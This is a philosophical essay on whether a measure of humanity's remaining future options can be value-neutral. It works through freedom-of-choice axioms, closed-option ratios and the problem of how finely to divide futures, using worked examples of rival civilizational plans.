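# Whether a measure of humanity's remaining options can be value-neutral

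## What a measure of remaining options does, and what would make it neutral

Long-term strategy is the study of how present decisions will affect a civilization over centuries or longer. These decisions are hard to judge because people disagree about what a good future would be, and earlier generations who felt sure of the answer often look wrong to their descendants. Some strategists therefore propose judging a decision by how many possible futures it leaves open. They reason that a civilization that does not yet know where it should go can at least avoid ruling things out too early. The range of futures left open is usually called optionality.

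Several writers restated the proposal in 2026, most of them out of concern that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might force irreversible decisions. Applying the proposal requires a way to measure which of two plans preserves more optionality. Economists and philosophers have worked since at least 1990 on a smaller version of this problem, which is how to rank the sets of alternatives open to a single person by the freedom of choice they offer. Much of their dispute is about whether they can rank these sets without judging what is worth choosing. The same question arises when ranking plans for a whole civilization.

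### Why strategists want to keep futures open

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a plain version of the case in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He rejects designing a utopia and aiming for it, because past utopias have a poor record. He also doubts that solving urgent problems one by one is enough, because he expects the transition to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in every domain) to bring many huge problems at once, and someone will have to rank them. He proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody can yet describe that future. Similarly, a teenager who has no idea what to do in life can still see that a good education keeps options open.

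MacAskill borrows from John Rawls the idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, and suggests that societies have them too, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He puts optionality on a separate list, of conditions that help a society steer towards the best states and away from dystopias, along with reflection on values and good collective deliberation. So he justifies optionality by where it is likely to lead.

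The philosopher Toby Ord made a related case at a London conference in 2019. Extinction, he said, would eliminate every possibility but one. An unrecoverable collapse of civilization would leave only "a narrow range of meager options", and a permanent totalitarian regime would leave a narrow range of terrible ones. He wanted humanity to reach safety first, then take as long as it needs to work out which future is best. He also argued that people can arrive at this goal from very different moral starting points, whether they begin with concern for those alive at the time of the catastrophe, for the generations it would prevent, for what we owe our ancestors, for the virtues of humanity as a whole, or for our possibly unique place in the universe.

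That is probably the best evidence that rival views can share the goal. The five starting points agree that extinction, collapse and permanent tyranny are disasters, but the argument doesn't show that they would also agree about two plans that both avoid disaster and leave different futures open. When an interviewer asked which worldviews the argument fails to reach, Ord said he had not gone through everything that everyone believes and had kept to considerations he finds compelling himself.

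Ord's wording also combines the range of possible futures with how good they are, which a measure has to keep separate. *The precipice* (Ord 2020) describes losing our potential as getting locked into "a bad set of futures", and deliberately leaves open exactly how a set of possible futures determines that potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves suggests, without claiming a watertight argument, that a loss of potential, on its best reading, is equivalent to a loss of expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. If she is right, a strategist cannot use "potential" to avoid the question of which futures are good, because measuring potential would require answering it.

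The architect Indy Johar makes the boldest claim to neutrality. In an essay for Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, he defines civilizational optionality as the degrees of freedom a civilization retains to respond to shocks, including those it cannot name. He calls it a strategic variable and "not a moral preference". He contrasts it with longtermism, the school of MacAskill and Ord, which gives great weight to effects on the far future. In his view, longtermists care about the continuity of civilization, which could survive along one thin and brittle path. This seems unfair to Ord, who counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe even if civilization continues.

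Johar's own definition also contains moral preferences. Later in the essay he redefines optionality as a society's capacity to stay within viable biophysical limits, stabilise basic goods such as food and water, sustain legitimacy, keep inequality from becoming explosive and avoid permanent war. These are political aims, even if most people would welcome them, and a score built from them would rise whenever a plan reduced dangerous inequality. In *Civilizational Optioneering*, a lecture to the same foundation, Johar (2026) says he ultimately wants to preserve a planet that has become aware of itself through humans, machines and ecosystems together, which is a contestable conception of the good. He adds that nobody can list the possible futures, so the downside of a collapse in optionality is effectively infinite. This may be a fair reason for caution, but it gives no way to rank two plans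 that each close off some options, since the loss would be infinite for both.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also from Forethought, turns the idea into policy. It proposes delaying irreversible decisions, for instance through a temporary ban on claiming resources in space or through clauses that oblige states to reauthorise major treaties. It also illustrates the trade-offs with an example. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Let V be the value of a surviving future without that government. Refusing the government then has an expected value of 0.99V and accepting it has 0.95V, so a rule based only on avoiding existential catastrophe would favour the worse plan. This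 result depends on the 5% figure, which is an estimate of value. Someone who wanted to compare the plans by the range of futures they leave open would instead have to weigh a guaranteed narrowing of that range against a 1% chance of losing all of it.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), two researchers at the organisation LawAI, want to keep options open for democratic governments so that they remain able to make good decisions about transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. For now, they think, governments should avoid overregulation while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they would need in a wide range of scenarios. The proposal may well be sensible, but a legal power that widens a government's options can narrow a company's or a citizen's, so "preserve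 optionality" does not mean much without specifying whose options to preserve.

### From futures to a score

A *future* is a possible long-run course of a civilization, described at some level of detail. An *option* is a future, or a group of futures that the evaluator treats as one, that someone can still bring about. The *opportunity set* of an agent or a civilization contains all the options open to it at a given time. An *optionality metric* ranks or scores opportunity sets by how much choice they contain.

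Suppose that Plan A leaves open a dictatorship (D) and three variants of a federation of free states (F1, F2 and F3), and that Plan B leaves open F1, an elected world state (W) and a low-technology pastoral society (P).

| | Options left open | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | F1, F2, F3, D | 4 |
| Plan B | F1, W, P | 3 |

The simplest metric, the *simple count*, is the number of options in an opportunity set. By this metric, Plan A beats Plan B 4 to 3. Each plan closes futures that the other keeps open. Plan A closes W and P, and Plan B closes F2, F3 and D.

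The count looks like bare arithmetic, but it rests on five steps that every optionality metric takes in some form.

1. The evaluator divides the possible futures into options. Here the three federations entered as three options, and the elected world state, which presumably could also take several forms, entered as one.
2. She decides which options to admit. The dictatorship got in, so Plan A earns a point for keeping it possible, which many people would call a reason against the plan.
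3. She gives each option a weight. All the weights here are equal.
4. She adds up across people or groups. In the example this step is invisible, because the count treats the whole civilization as a single chooser.
5. She compares the totals.

For a large family of metrics the first four steps fit into one formula:

score = Σᵢ aᵢ · Σₓ g(x) · wᵢ(x)

The outer sum runs over the people or groups i whose options count, and aᵢ is each one's share in the total. The inner sum runs over the options x open to i, once the evaluator has divided the futures into options. The term g(x) is 1 if she admits x and 0 if she leaves it out, and wᵢ(x) is the weight of x for i. The simple count has one chooser and sets every term to 1, so Plan A scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Metrics that depend on how similar the options in a set are to one another do not fit this formula, but whoever builds them faces the same decisions.

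Comparing the final numbers also involves a choice about what they mean. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote 2021) describes measuring freedom as assigning numbers to people so that the order of the numbers, and perhaps their differences and ratios, match real relations between degrees of freedom. If only the order of 4 and 3 is meaningful, Plan A offers more choice, but we can't say how much more. If the ratio is meaningful too, Plan A offers a third more, and a strategist could ask how much sacrifice or risk that extra third is worth.

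Disputes about the inflation rate are partly technical, because economists share a clear concept, how much prices rise, and argue over how to estimate it. Cote thinks disputes about measuring freedom are different, because people who measure it differently disagree about what freedom is. The same seems true of optionality. The simple count and its competitors are not estimates of one agreed quantity, so nobody can choose between them by measuring more carefully.

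Cote also draws on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between the opportunity aspect of freedom, which concerns what people can actually achieve, and its process aspect, which concerns whether they choose without interference. An optionality metric measures only the opportunity aspect. If two plans differed only in that one would reach F1 by a vote and the other by decree, they would have the same opportunity set and the same score.

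### Three things "neutral" can mean

A strategist who calls a measure of humanity's remaining options neutral may mean that computing it requires no value judgments, that the score favours no conception of the good, or that the verdict stays the same under every reasonable way of computing it. People easily confuse these claims, and a measure can satisfy one of them and fail another.

Ian Carter, a political philosopher at Pavia who developed a well-known physical measure of freedom, distinguishes value-free concepts from value-neutral ones in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with Costella (2021). A concept is *value-free* if its definition contains no ethically evaluative words, so it either is value-free or isn't. A concept is *value-neutral* if it does not imply that any one ethical position in a given set is superior to the others. Value-neutrality therefore depends on which positions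 are in the set, and it comes in degrees. Carter used to call his own measure value-neutral but now prefers "value-free", so "value-neutral" in the older literature may mean what he now calls value-free.

A metric can be value-free without being neutral, or neutral without being value-free. Suppose a metric counts only futures in which civilization uses more energy than it does today. Its definition contains no ethical term, and an engineer could apply it without any view about the good life. Yet it does not count the pastoral society in Plan B, so anyone who used it to choose between plans would be siding with supporters of growth against supporters of P. Now suppose a metric leaves out futures that involve gross cruelty. "Cruelty" is an ethical term, so the metric is not value-free, but it favours nobody among people who agree about what counts as gross cruelty.

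Carter's reason for wanting either property is that freedom has value as such, beyond the value of the particular things a person is free to do. He calls this its non-specific value. If someone weights each option by how good it is and adds up the results, the total measures how good the options are, and talk of "how much freedom" becomes redundant. Similarly, a strategist who weights futures by their goodness ends up with something close to expected value as Greaves understands it, and the word "optionality" adds nothing.

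Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, lists reasons why liberals want a neutral ranking of liberties, including the fallibility of the state's judgments, the progress that comes from letting people experiment, and the wrong of coercing people for reasons they reasonably reject. The argument from fallibility is the easiest to extend to civilizations, and it is more or less the one MacAskill makes. Garnett defines a state action as neutral towards certain citizens concerning certain disputes if it does not treat them differently on the basis of those disputes. A metric could therefore be neutral between people who prefer F1 and people who prefer F2, but partial between admirers of the world state and admirers of the pastoral society. A claim that a metric is neutral is incomplete unless it specifies the disputes. For the same reason, Garnett thinks a neutral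 ranking may contain some value judgments, provided they do not bear on the specified disputes.

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that any of this can succeed. Carter measures freedom by the extent of the physical changes a person can make, and Sugden asked in 2003 why a physicist's perspective should have priority over a biologist's or an artist's. He concluded that every measure of opportunity depends on some evaluative perspective. Carter told Costella that Sugden has refuted a third property, *value-independence*, which a concept has when people can justify its definition without any ethical considerations. Carter does not need this property, because he can have ethical reasons for choosing a metric whose definition contains no ethical terms.

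Garnett thinks this reply somewhat misreads Sugden, whose complaint concerns originality. Anyone who values freedom because it lets people develop in unforeseen ways needs a metric that is neutral between all conceivable outlooks, including those nobody has thought of yet, and deciding what to measure already favors some outlooks over others. Garnett still sides with Carter. He argues that our reasons for valuing opportunity are reasons for valuing it under some particular understanding, and that we can use those same reasons to work out which metric fits best.

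That seems right about liberal states, but it helps less with long-term strategy. Carter and Garnett argue openly from liberal commitments, so they can accept a metric that rests on them. Strategists turned to optionality because they hoped to act without first agreeing on what is good. If they defend their metric with an ethical argument, people who reject the argument have no reason to accept the ranking. Sugden's worry about originality is also more serious over centuries, because the futures that matter most may be ones that nobody can yet describe, let alone list.

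The third meaning of neutral may offer a solution. If every reasonable metric ranked Plan A above Plan B, it would matter little why someone had picked a particular one. Neither value-freeness nor value-neutrality guarantees such agreement. Two people can each count options without using any ethical terms and still rank the plans differently, because they divided the futures differently before counting. The simple count may look like the natural default because economists have derived it from a few innocuous-looking axioms, but those axioms apply only after someone has drawn up the list of options. For Plans A and B, the first claim to neutrality therefore holds only in the sense that anyone who accepts the list will get the same count.

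## Counting every option equally

The simple count is a default because of a theorem. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms that they called plausible, and showed that anyone who accepts all three must rank opportunity sets by the number of options they contain, a principle they called "naive". If the theorem carries over to civilizations, a strategist who uses the count only has to defend the axioms, without claiming that any future is better than another.

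### Three axioms and a short proof

The economist James Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives a compact version of the proof. He starts from a finite list of options and a relation, "offers at least as much freedom as", between opportunity sets. Every set stands in this relation to itself, and the relation is transitive, so if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B as C, then A offers at least as much as C. Foster does not assume that every two sets are comparable. Two sets tie when each offers at least as much freedom as the other. The axioms are:

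- *Equal treatment of single options.* Any two sets with exactly one option offer the same freedom, whatever the option is. A civilization that can only become a dictatorship has as much choice as one that can only become a federation, since neither has any.
- *Strict gain from a second option.* A set with two options offers more freedom than a set with only one of them.
- *Independence from shared options.* If two sets both gain an option that neither had, or both lose an option that they shared, their ranking stays the same.

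The proof takes four steps.

1. Independence covers one shared option at a time. Applying it repeatedly covers any number of shared options.
2. Sets of equal size tie. Sets with one option tie by equal treatment. Suppose that all sets of some size tie, and let A and B each have one option more than that. If A and B share an option, remove it from both. The remainders tie by supposition, and putting the shared option back preserves the tie. If they share nothing, remove an option a from A and an option b from B. The remainders again tie, and adding a to both shows that A ties with a copy of B in which a replaces b. This copy ties with B itself, because {a} ties with {b} and the two sets share everything else. So A ties with B.
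3. An extra option always adds freedom. Take any set B, an option b in it and an option x outside it. By strict gain, {b, x} beats {b}. Adding the rest of B to both sides shows that B with x beats B without it.
4. Larger sets win. If A has more options than B, pick a part of A with exactly as many options as B. A beats that part by step 3, and the part ties with B by step 2, so A beats B.

Each axiom concerns very small sets or a single added option, but together they rank every pair of sets. *Set inclusion* assumes much less. It ranks one set as offering at least as much choice as another only if the first contains every option in the second. It does not rank Plan A (F1, F2, F3, D) against Plan B (F1, W, P), since each keeps a future that the other closes.

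Applying the proof to these plans shows the drawback of the extra verdict. If the evaluator sets D aside and removes the shared option F1, {F2, F3} remains against {W, P}. Equal treatment lets the evaluator swap F2 for W and F3 for P, so the plans tie, and Plan A then wins because it also keeps the dictatorship possible. The evaluator could instead set F3 aside. The dictatorship would then cancel out the pastoral society, and Plan A would win because it also keeps the third federation possible. The axioms don't make either description more accurate than the other.

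### Which axiom does the work

Foster weakens the axioms one by one to see how much of the result still holds. He replaces strict gain with the requirement that a second option never reduces freedom, since a second option may be worthless to the chooser. Two rankings remain: the simple count and the ranking on which all sets are equal. All single options tie with one another, and so do all pairs. If one pair ranks above a single option, every pair ranks above every single option, and the original theorem applies. If one pair ties with a single option, they all do, and independence extends the tie to sets of every size. So strict gain only rules out the second ranking, which nobody would want to use.

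Independence combines two requirements. The ranking of two sets must stay the same when both gain the same option, and also when both lose the same option. Foster regards the first requirement as fundamental to the notion of freedom and the second as too strong. Suppose that F1 and F2 together offer more freedom than W alone, and that both sets then gain a vast range of further futures. The original difference might plausibly stop mattering, leaving the enlarged sets tied, but the second requirement would then imply that the original sets were tied too.

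If we keep only the part about gaining, the milder requirement on second options, and equal treatment, the only measures left are counts capped at some number k. A set scores its number of options or k, whichever is smaller. If k is 1, all sets score the same, and if k is the total number of options on the list, the measure is the simple count. The two plans involve six options between them, so k can run from 1 to 6. The plans tie when k is 3 or less, and when k is 4 or more, Plan A scores 4 and Plan B scores 3.

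Cote cites the philosopher Joseph Raz for the view that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, and one could read the ceiling k as the number at which a range becomes adequate. But the axioms do not determine k, so someone has to judge how much choice is enough for a civilization. With a ceiling of 3, a plan that preserves three futures scores the same as one that preserves a million.

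Dropping equal treatment has a much larger effect. Foster writes each opportunity set as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each option the set contains. By the theorem, one set offers at least as much freedom as another exactly when the sum of its row is at least as large. Economics has many such results, in which a ranking that satisfies an independence condition becomes a sum of separate terms. Equal treatment makes all the terms the same. Foster suggests that without it the result might be a weighted count, in which each option has its own positive weight, but he raises this as a question and does not prove it.

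Weighted counts satisfy the other two axioms, because a second option with a positive weight always adds something and a shared option adds the same amount to both totals. If W and P each have a weight of 2 and every other option has a weight of 1, Plan A scores 4 and Plan B scores 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. This reverses the ranking, and the only axiom that fails is equal treatment. The verdict for Plan A therefore depends on giving every option the same weight, which is a judgment about the options even though it contains no ethical words.

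Cote nevertheless defends equal treatment, holding that two people who each have no choice are obviously equally unfree. This seems right as a claim about how much choice they have. It is less helpful to strategists such as Ord, who say they want to preserve humanity's potential. A civilization that can only become a federation of free states and one that can only become a dictatorship have equally little choice, but hardly anyone would say they have equal potential.

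Foster's defence of the count is more limited. He reads the theorem as showing what an evaluator can do when she cannot tell options apart by anything that matters. Complaints that the count ignores quality are then weak, because she has no information about quality. Once she knows the chooser's preferences, Foster thinks anyone who wants to ignore them has to justify doing so. He also refers to the "profound arbitrariness" of the count.

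Strategists who don't know which future is best can still know a lot about each one, so they can't defend equal weights just by claiming to be uninformed. They have to describe a future to list it, and "dictatorship" is already an informative description. They could instead argue that the civilization is equally likely to end up wanting any of the futures, but that claim needs its own evidence.

According to Cote, Pattanaik and Xu found it absurd that one set should offer more freedom than another just because it has more members, even though their own theorem implies this. They later rejected conditions that had led to the result. In one of their examples, someone who can travel by train or by car seems to have more freedom than someone who can travel by blue car or by red car, though each has two options. The axioms rule this out because {train} ties with {red car} by equal treatment, and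 adding the blue car to both sets must produce another tie.

This example also complicates Foster's diagnosis. He traces the count to equal treatment because he considers it safe to assume that adding the same option to two sets preserves their ranking, and the travel case challenges that assumption. Someone could agree that a lone train and a lone red car offer equal freedom, namely none, and still insist that the train adds more to a set that already contains a blue car. An evaluator can therefore avoid the count in at least two ways, by giving options different weights from the start or by letting what an option adds depend on what else is in the set. Either way, the evaluator needs to know what the options are like, which counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

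### Whether closed options matter

All of these rankings look only at the options that remain open, but some philosophers think a measure of freedom must also take account of the options that someone has closed. *How Free* (Steiner 1983) opens with awkward comparisons, such as whether a dirt farmer in the Appalachians enjoys more personal liberty than the inmate of a well-appointed modern prison. In a passage quoted in *Freedom and its Distribution* (Schmidt 2013), Steiner argues that liberty is a relation between people. A member of an advanced society can do many more things than her counterpart elsewhere, but other people also stop her from doing many more things that she could otherwise do, so counting only what she can do would confuse liberty with ability.

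He therefore measures freedom by the ratio F/(F+U), where F is the number of options open to a person and U is the number that other people have closed. The formula expresses two principles. A person is freer if more options are open to her, and less free if others have closed more. Cote points out that many formulas satisfy both principles, offering F−U and F/(1+U) as alternatives, and that the principles alone settle a comparison only when one person has at least as many open options as another and no more closed ones. The philosopher Matthew Kramer squares the numerator, which gives F²/(F+U).

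One person has 10 options open and none closed, while another has 100 open and 5 closed. The last column shows what happens if the second person's closed options rise from 5 to 10.

| Rule | 10 open, 0 closed | 100 open, 5 closed | 100 open, 10 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/(F+U) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| F−U | 10 | 95 | 90 |
| F/(1+U) | 10 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| F²/(F+U) | 10 | 95.2 | 90.9 |

Under the ratio, the person with ten options is freer than the person with a hundred. She is much less free under both the difference and Kramer's formula. Under F/(1+U), she is less free when the other person has 5 closed options and freer when the other person has 10. All four formulas satisfy both principles.

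The ratio gives this result because it cannot exceed 1, and anyone with no closed options scores 1. Kramer objected with the case of Gertrud, a cave explorer trapped by a landslide. In his view, no one has made her unfree to leave, because nature confined her. Schmidt supposes that she still has ten options in the cave, such as singing a song, and notes that the ratio gives her a score of 1, the same as someone with ten million open options and none closed.

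Squaring the numerator fixes this, because the formula then reduces to F when nothing is closed. Cote calls the exponent arbitrary, but Schmidt's reason for it is that each additional option then adds the same amount when no options are closed. A higher exponent would make each new option add more than the last, and one between 1 and 2 would make each add less. This justifies the choice only for people who think options should add equal amounts, and Cote asks whether freedom might instead show diminishing returns, as welfare does with money. Schmidt also describes a version with an adjustable weight r on closed options, F²/(F+rU). In the example, the person with ten options comes out ahead once r exceeds 180. We can't judge from either principle whether 180 is too high.

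Schmidt thinks the two camps are measuring different things. His Choice-Freedom is a person's range of options, weighted by their value, and closed options do not affect it. Normative Freedom is how much of her fair share of freedom a person has, given what others could have done for her. Gertrud has very little Choice-Freedom but no complaint against anyone, so a perfect score is correct for her Normative Freedom.

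Counting only the closed options would not work either. Schmidt imagines a member of a small rainforest community who has 5 options open and 15 closed by reckless officials, and a comfortable city dweller with 10,000 open and 16 closed. By this count, the city dweller has the stronger complaint, which is hard to believe.

Anyone who wants closed options to matter must also give up the theorem. Suppose two people each have one option, and others have closed nine options for the first person and none for the second. The ratio is 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second, but the axiom that treats single options equally requires a tie. Cote concludes that the measure is at fault, while someone persuaded by Steiner would reject the axiom.

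### Share of potential or number of futures

Strategists face the same choice when they describe a plan by how much of humanity's potential it retains or by how many futures it keeps open. The two descriptions are equivalent in one kind of case, where the plans start from the same fixed list of N futures and each future is either open or closed. Then U = N−F, so all four formulas rise whenever F rises, and counting closed futures as well as open ones doesn't change which plan ranks higher. For example, if Plan A keeps 4 of 6 futures and Plan B keeps 3, the ratio gives 0.67 against 0.5, the difference gives 2 against 0, and the other two formulas also favour Plan A.

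The agreement disappears when a plan can create futures as well as close them, which is what people expect of powerful new technologies. Suppose that a civilization has ten futures open to it. A cautious plan keeps all ten and adds none. An expansive plan develops technologies that close five of the original ten and make 95 new futures possible, so that 100 are open and 5 are closed. By number of futures, the expansive plan wins by 100 to 10. Its share of potential depends on what the evaluator puts in the denominator:

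| What counts as the whole | Cautious plan | Expansive plan |
|---|---|---|
| The ten original futures | 100% | 50% |
| Every future that was open at some point under the plan | 100% | 95% |
| Every future that either plan could have opened | 10% | 95% |

The last row reverses the order because it counts futures that the cautious plan never makes possible as futures the plan has closed. Whether that is fair depends on whether a civilization loses something by never acquiring it, which can't be determined by counting.

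Whether a strategist should use the number or the share of futures seems to depend on why she wanted optionality. MacAskill values optionality for where it is likely to lead. This gives him some reason to care about the number, because a larger collection is more likely to include a very good future, provided that the additions are not all bad. Someone who thinks closing a future wrongs later generations has more reason to care about the share, but she then needs a view about what those generations were entitled to. Schmidt openly accepts the need for such a view when measuring the freedom of persons. The denominator of his measure is the freedom someone would have in a better distribution, so a slaveholder can score above 1.

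The share can also rise even if no new futures open. On Kramer's account, which Schmidt follows here, an option counts as closed only if the person could take it once others stopped preventing her. Schmidt describes a captive whom a sadist has tied to a bed. She swallows a pill that leaves her unable to stand up even if untied. She has gained no abilities, but many of her closed options now count as inabilities instead, so the measure rates her as freer. Schmidt can accept a similar result for Normative Freedom, because no one can now put the captive in a better position.

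The result would be perverse for a civilization. Suppose that a treaty forbids 5 futures and leaves 100 open, and that the civilization then permanently loses the knowledge needed to bring about the 5 forbidden futures. Those futures no longer count as closed, so the ratio of open futures to open and closed futures combined rises from about 0.95 to 1. A strategist who used this measure would prefer the permanent loss to a treaty that a later generation could repeal.

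## Deciding where one future ends and the next begins

The counts and ratios discussed so far start from a given list of futures. Whoever draws up that list must decide its *grain*, which is how finely it divides the possible futures into separate options. A *refinement* is a finer grain made by splitting one or more options into several.

### Two plans at three grains

Evaluators could describe Plans A and B with more or fewer than six options. Suppose the three federations differ only in how they share tax revenue among their member states. An evaluator with no interest in tax could treat them as one option, F, and count it as open whenever a plan leaves any of the three variants open. An evaluator who cares about constitutions might split the elected world state into presidential, parliamentary and directly democratic types (W1, W2 and W3).

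| Grain | Plan A | Plan B | Higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | F1, F2, F3, D (4) | F1, W, P (3) | Plan A |
| Federations merged | F, D (2) | F, W, P (3) | Plan B |
| World state split | F1, F2, F3, D (4) | F1, W1, W2, W3, P (5) | Plan B |

Both changes reverse the verdict, although each plan has the same effect on the world in all three rows. A ceiling on the count doesn't help. With a ceiling of 3, the plans tie on the original list, and Plan B wins 3 to 2 once the federations merge.

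The same trick can put either plan ahead in almost any pair. If opportunity set A has m options, B has n, and neither contains the other, then A has some option a that B lacks, and B has some option b that A lacks. Splitting only a into k variants raises A's count to m + k − 1, so A leads once k exceeds n − m + 1. Splitting only b instead raises B's count to n + k − 1, so B leads once k exceeds m − n + 1. For Plans A and B, m is 4 and n is 3, so Plan B leads once k exceeds 2, which is why three constitutional types were enough.

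But if A contains B, any variant that a split adds to B also belongs to A, so no refinement can put B ahead. A comparison therefore holds under every refinement exactly when one set contains the other, which leaves most pairs of plans unranked.

Even this result holds only if each option on the list is either wholly open or wholly closed. Suppose one plan keeps F1 and D while another keeps F1 and F2. Neither plan keeps every option that the other does. But if F1 and F2 are merged into F, the first plan keeps F and D while the second keeps only F, so the first appears to keep everything the second does. Merging can therefore make a plan look as if it sacrifices nothing when it closes a future that its rival keeps open.

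An evaluator can keep later splits from changing a plan's score by making the variants of an option share its weight. If W has a weight of 1, each of its three constitutional types gets a third, and Plan B scores 3 however finely she divides W. Someone who started with the three types at a weight of 1 each would give Plan B a score of 5, and would keep that score after merging them into a single option with a weight of 3. Both evaluators agree that splitting changes nothing, but they rank the plans differently because they began with different views of how much W should count.

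### One act or many

Philosophers of action have long argued over a smaller version of this problem. Someone flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the hallway, all with one movement of her finger. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that she performs one act, which we can describe in several ways. Alvin Goldman held that she performs a separate act for each property she exemplifies, such as flipping a switch or turning on a light.

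The seminar notes *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) set out the main arguments, including two from Goldman. In the first, John plays the piano, which wakes Smith and sends Jones to sleep. If John's playing the piano and his putting Jones to sleep were the same act, then his putting Jones to sleep would have woken Smith, which sounds false. A follower of Davidson can reply that the sentence is odd but true, since John put Jones to sleep by playing the piano. Goldman's second argument is that John kills someone by pulling a trigger but doesn't pull the trigger by killing someone. Nothing can stand in a one-way relation to itself, so the killing and the pulling must be two acts.

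Critics of Goldman reply that nobody performs a vast number of acts by flipping one switch. The notes suggest, on his behalf, that common sense may be a poor guide to how many acts someone has performed. That may be a fair defence of his metaphysics, but it would undermine any attempt to measure freedom by counting acts and checking the results against common sense.

The dispute matters for measurement because a single movement has indefinitely many properties. As Cote explains, if each property makes a separate act, then Steiner's ratio of open options to all options, open and closed, may have an infinite numerator and denominator, which would make its value arbitrary. Futures raise the same problem, since F1 can be described as a federation, as a federation with an upper house, or as a federation with an upper house that meets on Tuesdays. If each description counted as a separate option,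 every plan that kept F1 open would keep an unlimited number of options open.

Davidson's view removes this threat, because all those phrases can describe one future. But it settles only whether two descriptions refer to the same thing. Two federations that differ only in whether the upper house meets on Tuesdays or Wednesdays are different futures on anyone's view, and an evaluator still has to decide whether to count them as two options.

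### Carter's grid

Carter (1999), in *A measure of freedom*, tries to settle such questions physically, distinguishing actions by where and when they happen. This suits his view that freedom has non-specific value. Cote reconstructs his method, which has four parts.

1. *Bodily movements.* Carter follows Davidson and identifies every act with a movement of the body. A driver who extends her arm, puts it out of the window and signals a turn has done one thing.
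2. *Foreseeable consequences.* Counting movements alone would ignore what they bring about. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping and another can't, the first seems freer. So Carter gives each movement a weight proportional to the region of space and time that the movement and its foreseeable results take up.
3. *A grid.* Space and time are infinitely divisible, so there would still be infinitely many movements. Carter therefore picks a smallest unit of time and a smallest unit of volume. Each act becomes a path through the resulting grid, and a person can trace only finitely many paths.
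4. *No double counting.* A gunman could fire the same bullet along the same course with his left hand or his right. Where the results of two acts overlap in this way, Carter counts the shared region only once. He believes that this rule also gives credit for variety, which is a separate claim about diversity.

Carter then puts the weighted totals of open and closed paths into Steiner's ratio. The method gives finite numbers without using ethical vocabulary, but its users must first agree on the grid.

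Suppose one prisoner has a corridor half a metre wide and 10 metres long, and another has a room 3 metres square. If we lay a grid of one-metre squares against the walls and count every square that any part of the space covers, the corridor gets 10 squares and the room gets 9. With half-metre squares, the corridor gets 20 and the room gets 36. Changing only the size of the squares reverses the ranking. Carter's defenders could reply that he means very small units. As the squares shrink, the ratio of the counts approaches that of the floor areas, 5 to 9, and the exact unit stops making much difference.

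That reply raises the question, which Cote asks in a footnote, of why Carter counts at all. A volume can be measured without dividing space into grains. Carter could say that a person's freedom is the size of the region of space and time that she, and the events she could cause, could ever occupy. This would also avoid double counting, because a region has only one size.

Carter might answer that a region leaves out which actions a person can combine. Suppose two more prisoners can each leave their cells for the yard in the morning or for the library in the afternoon. The first may do both on the same day, and the second may do only one. The region each could occupy is the same, but the first has four possible days (yard, library, both or neither) and the second has three. This matters to Carter because *A measure of freedom* treats constraints as limits on which actions are physically possible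 together.

It is hard for him to tell the two prisoners apart without making the result depend on the units, though. If he counts every overlapping region only once, the weighted total seems to reduce to the size of the region, and the two prisoners tie. If he counts whole paths, the units matter again, and using smaller ones doesn't solve the problem. For example, if one person can choose among 10 positions along a line for one minute, that gives 10 paths, and if another can choose among 3 positions in each of two minutes, that gives 3 × 3 = 9. If the unit of length is halved, the totals become 20 and 6 × 6 = 36. Each further halving doubles the second total relative to the first, so their ratio never settles.

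Carter does not expect anyone to take these measurements. According to Cote, he proposes stand-ins, such as the market value of a person's possessions and skills, refined by a list of types of freedom drawn up without moral criteria. He does not provide the list, but he makes the weight of each type depend on its share of the person's physical freedom, so splitting a type in two need not raise the total. However, estimating those shares seems to require the measurements that the stand-ins were meant to avoid.

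### Physical differences and differences people care about

Even with an agreed unit, a physical grain probably does not track what people mean by choice. A federation and a dictatorship could occupy the same planet for the same thousand years, with similar cities and similar numbers of people. Measured by physical extension, they might differ less than two federations that dump their mining waste in different valleys. At the finest grain, nearly all the differences between futures would be in things nobody would bother to choose, such as the arrangement of sand in a desert. A plan could close off both the world state and the pastoral society and still score well if it left the sand free to settle in more ways. This strengthens Sugden's question about why a physicist's perspective should take priority.

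One reply is that human interests should determine how finely we divide futures. Cote allows for this when he defends the approach of listing options and proposing axioms. He says that someone comparing people's freedom of speech need not care how many sounds a person can utter, but may care whether she can criticise the government. He suggests sorting speech into types, such as anti-government speech, academic speech, religious speech and small talk, and comparing people by the types open to them.

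Chauncey Maher's theory of action would suit this reply. In *Action individuation*, he argues that actions are distinguished by their normative features, such as what licenses them and what they license, not by where they happen or what causes them. Maher is not writing about futures, but the idea extends to them fairly easily. Two federations would count as one option if they gave everyone the same rights and duties, while three types of world state would count as three if their constitutions authorised different people to do different things.

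Such a grain would be much closer to what people mean by a choice, but it depends on judgments about which differences are worth marking. Suppose an evaluator divides speech into eight types, including religious, hateful and pornographic speech. One government bans religious speech, leaving seven types open, and a second bans hateful and pornographic speech, leaving six. If another evaluator splits religious speech into four types by denomination, the first government still leaves seven types open, but the second government now leaves nine. People who take religion seriously are more likely to draw these finer distinctions, and doing so changes which government counts as freer.

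Cote accepts that an evaluator who specifies options by the features she finds salient is making value judgments. He thinks this shouldn't worry us much, because the axioms don't specify what counts as an option, and anyone who prefers to distinguish options physically, as Carter does, can do so. This seems right as a defence of the axioms, but a strategist who wants to rank two plans still has to decide what counts as an option.

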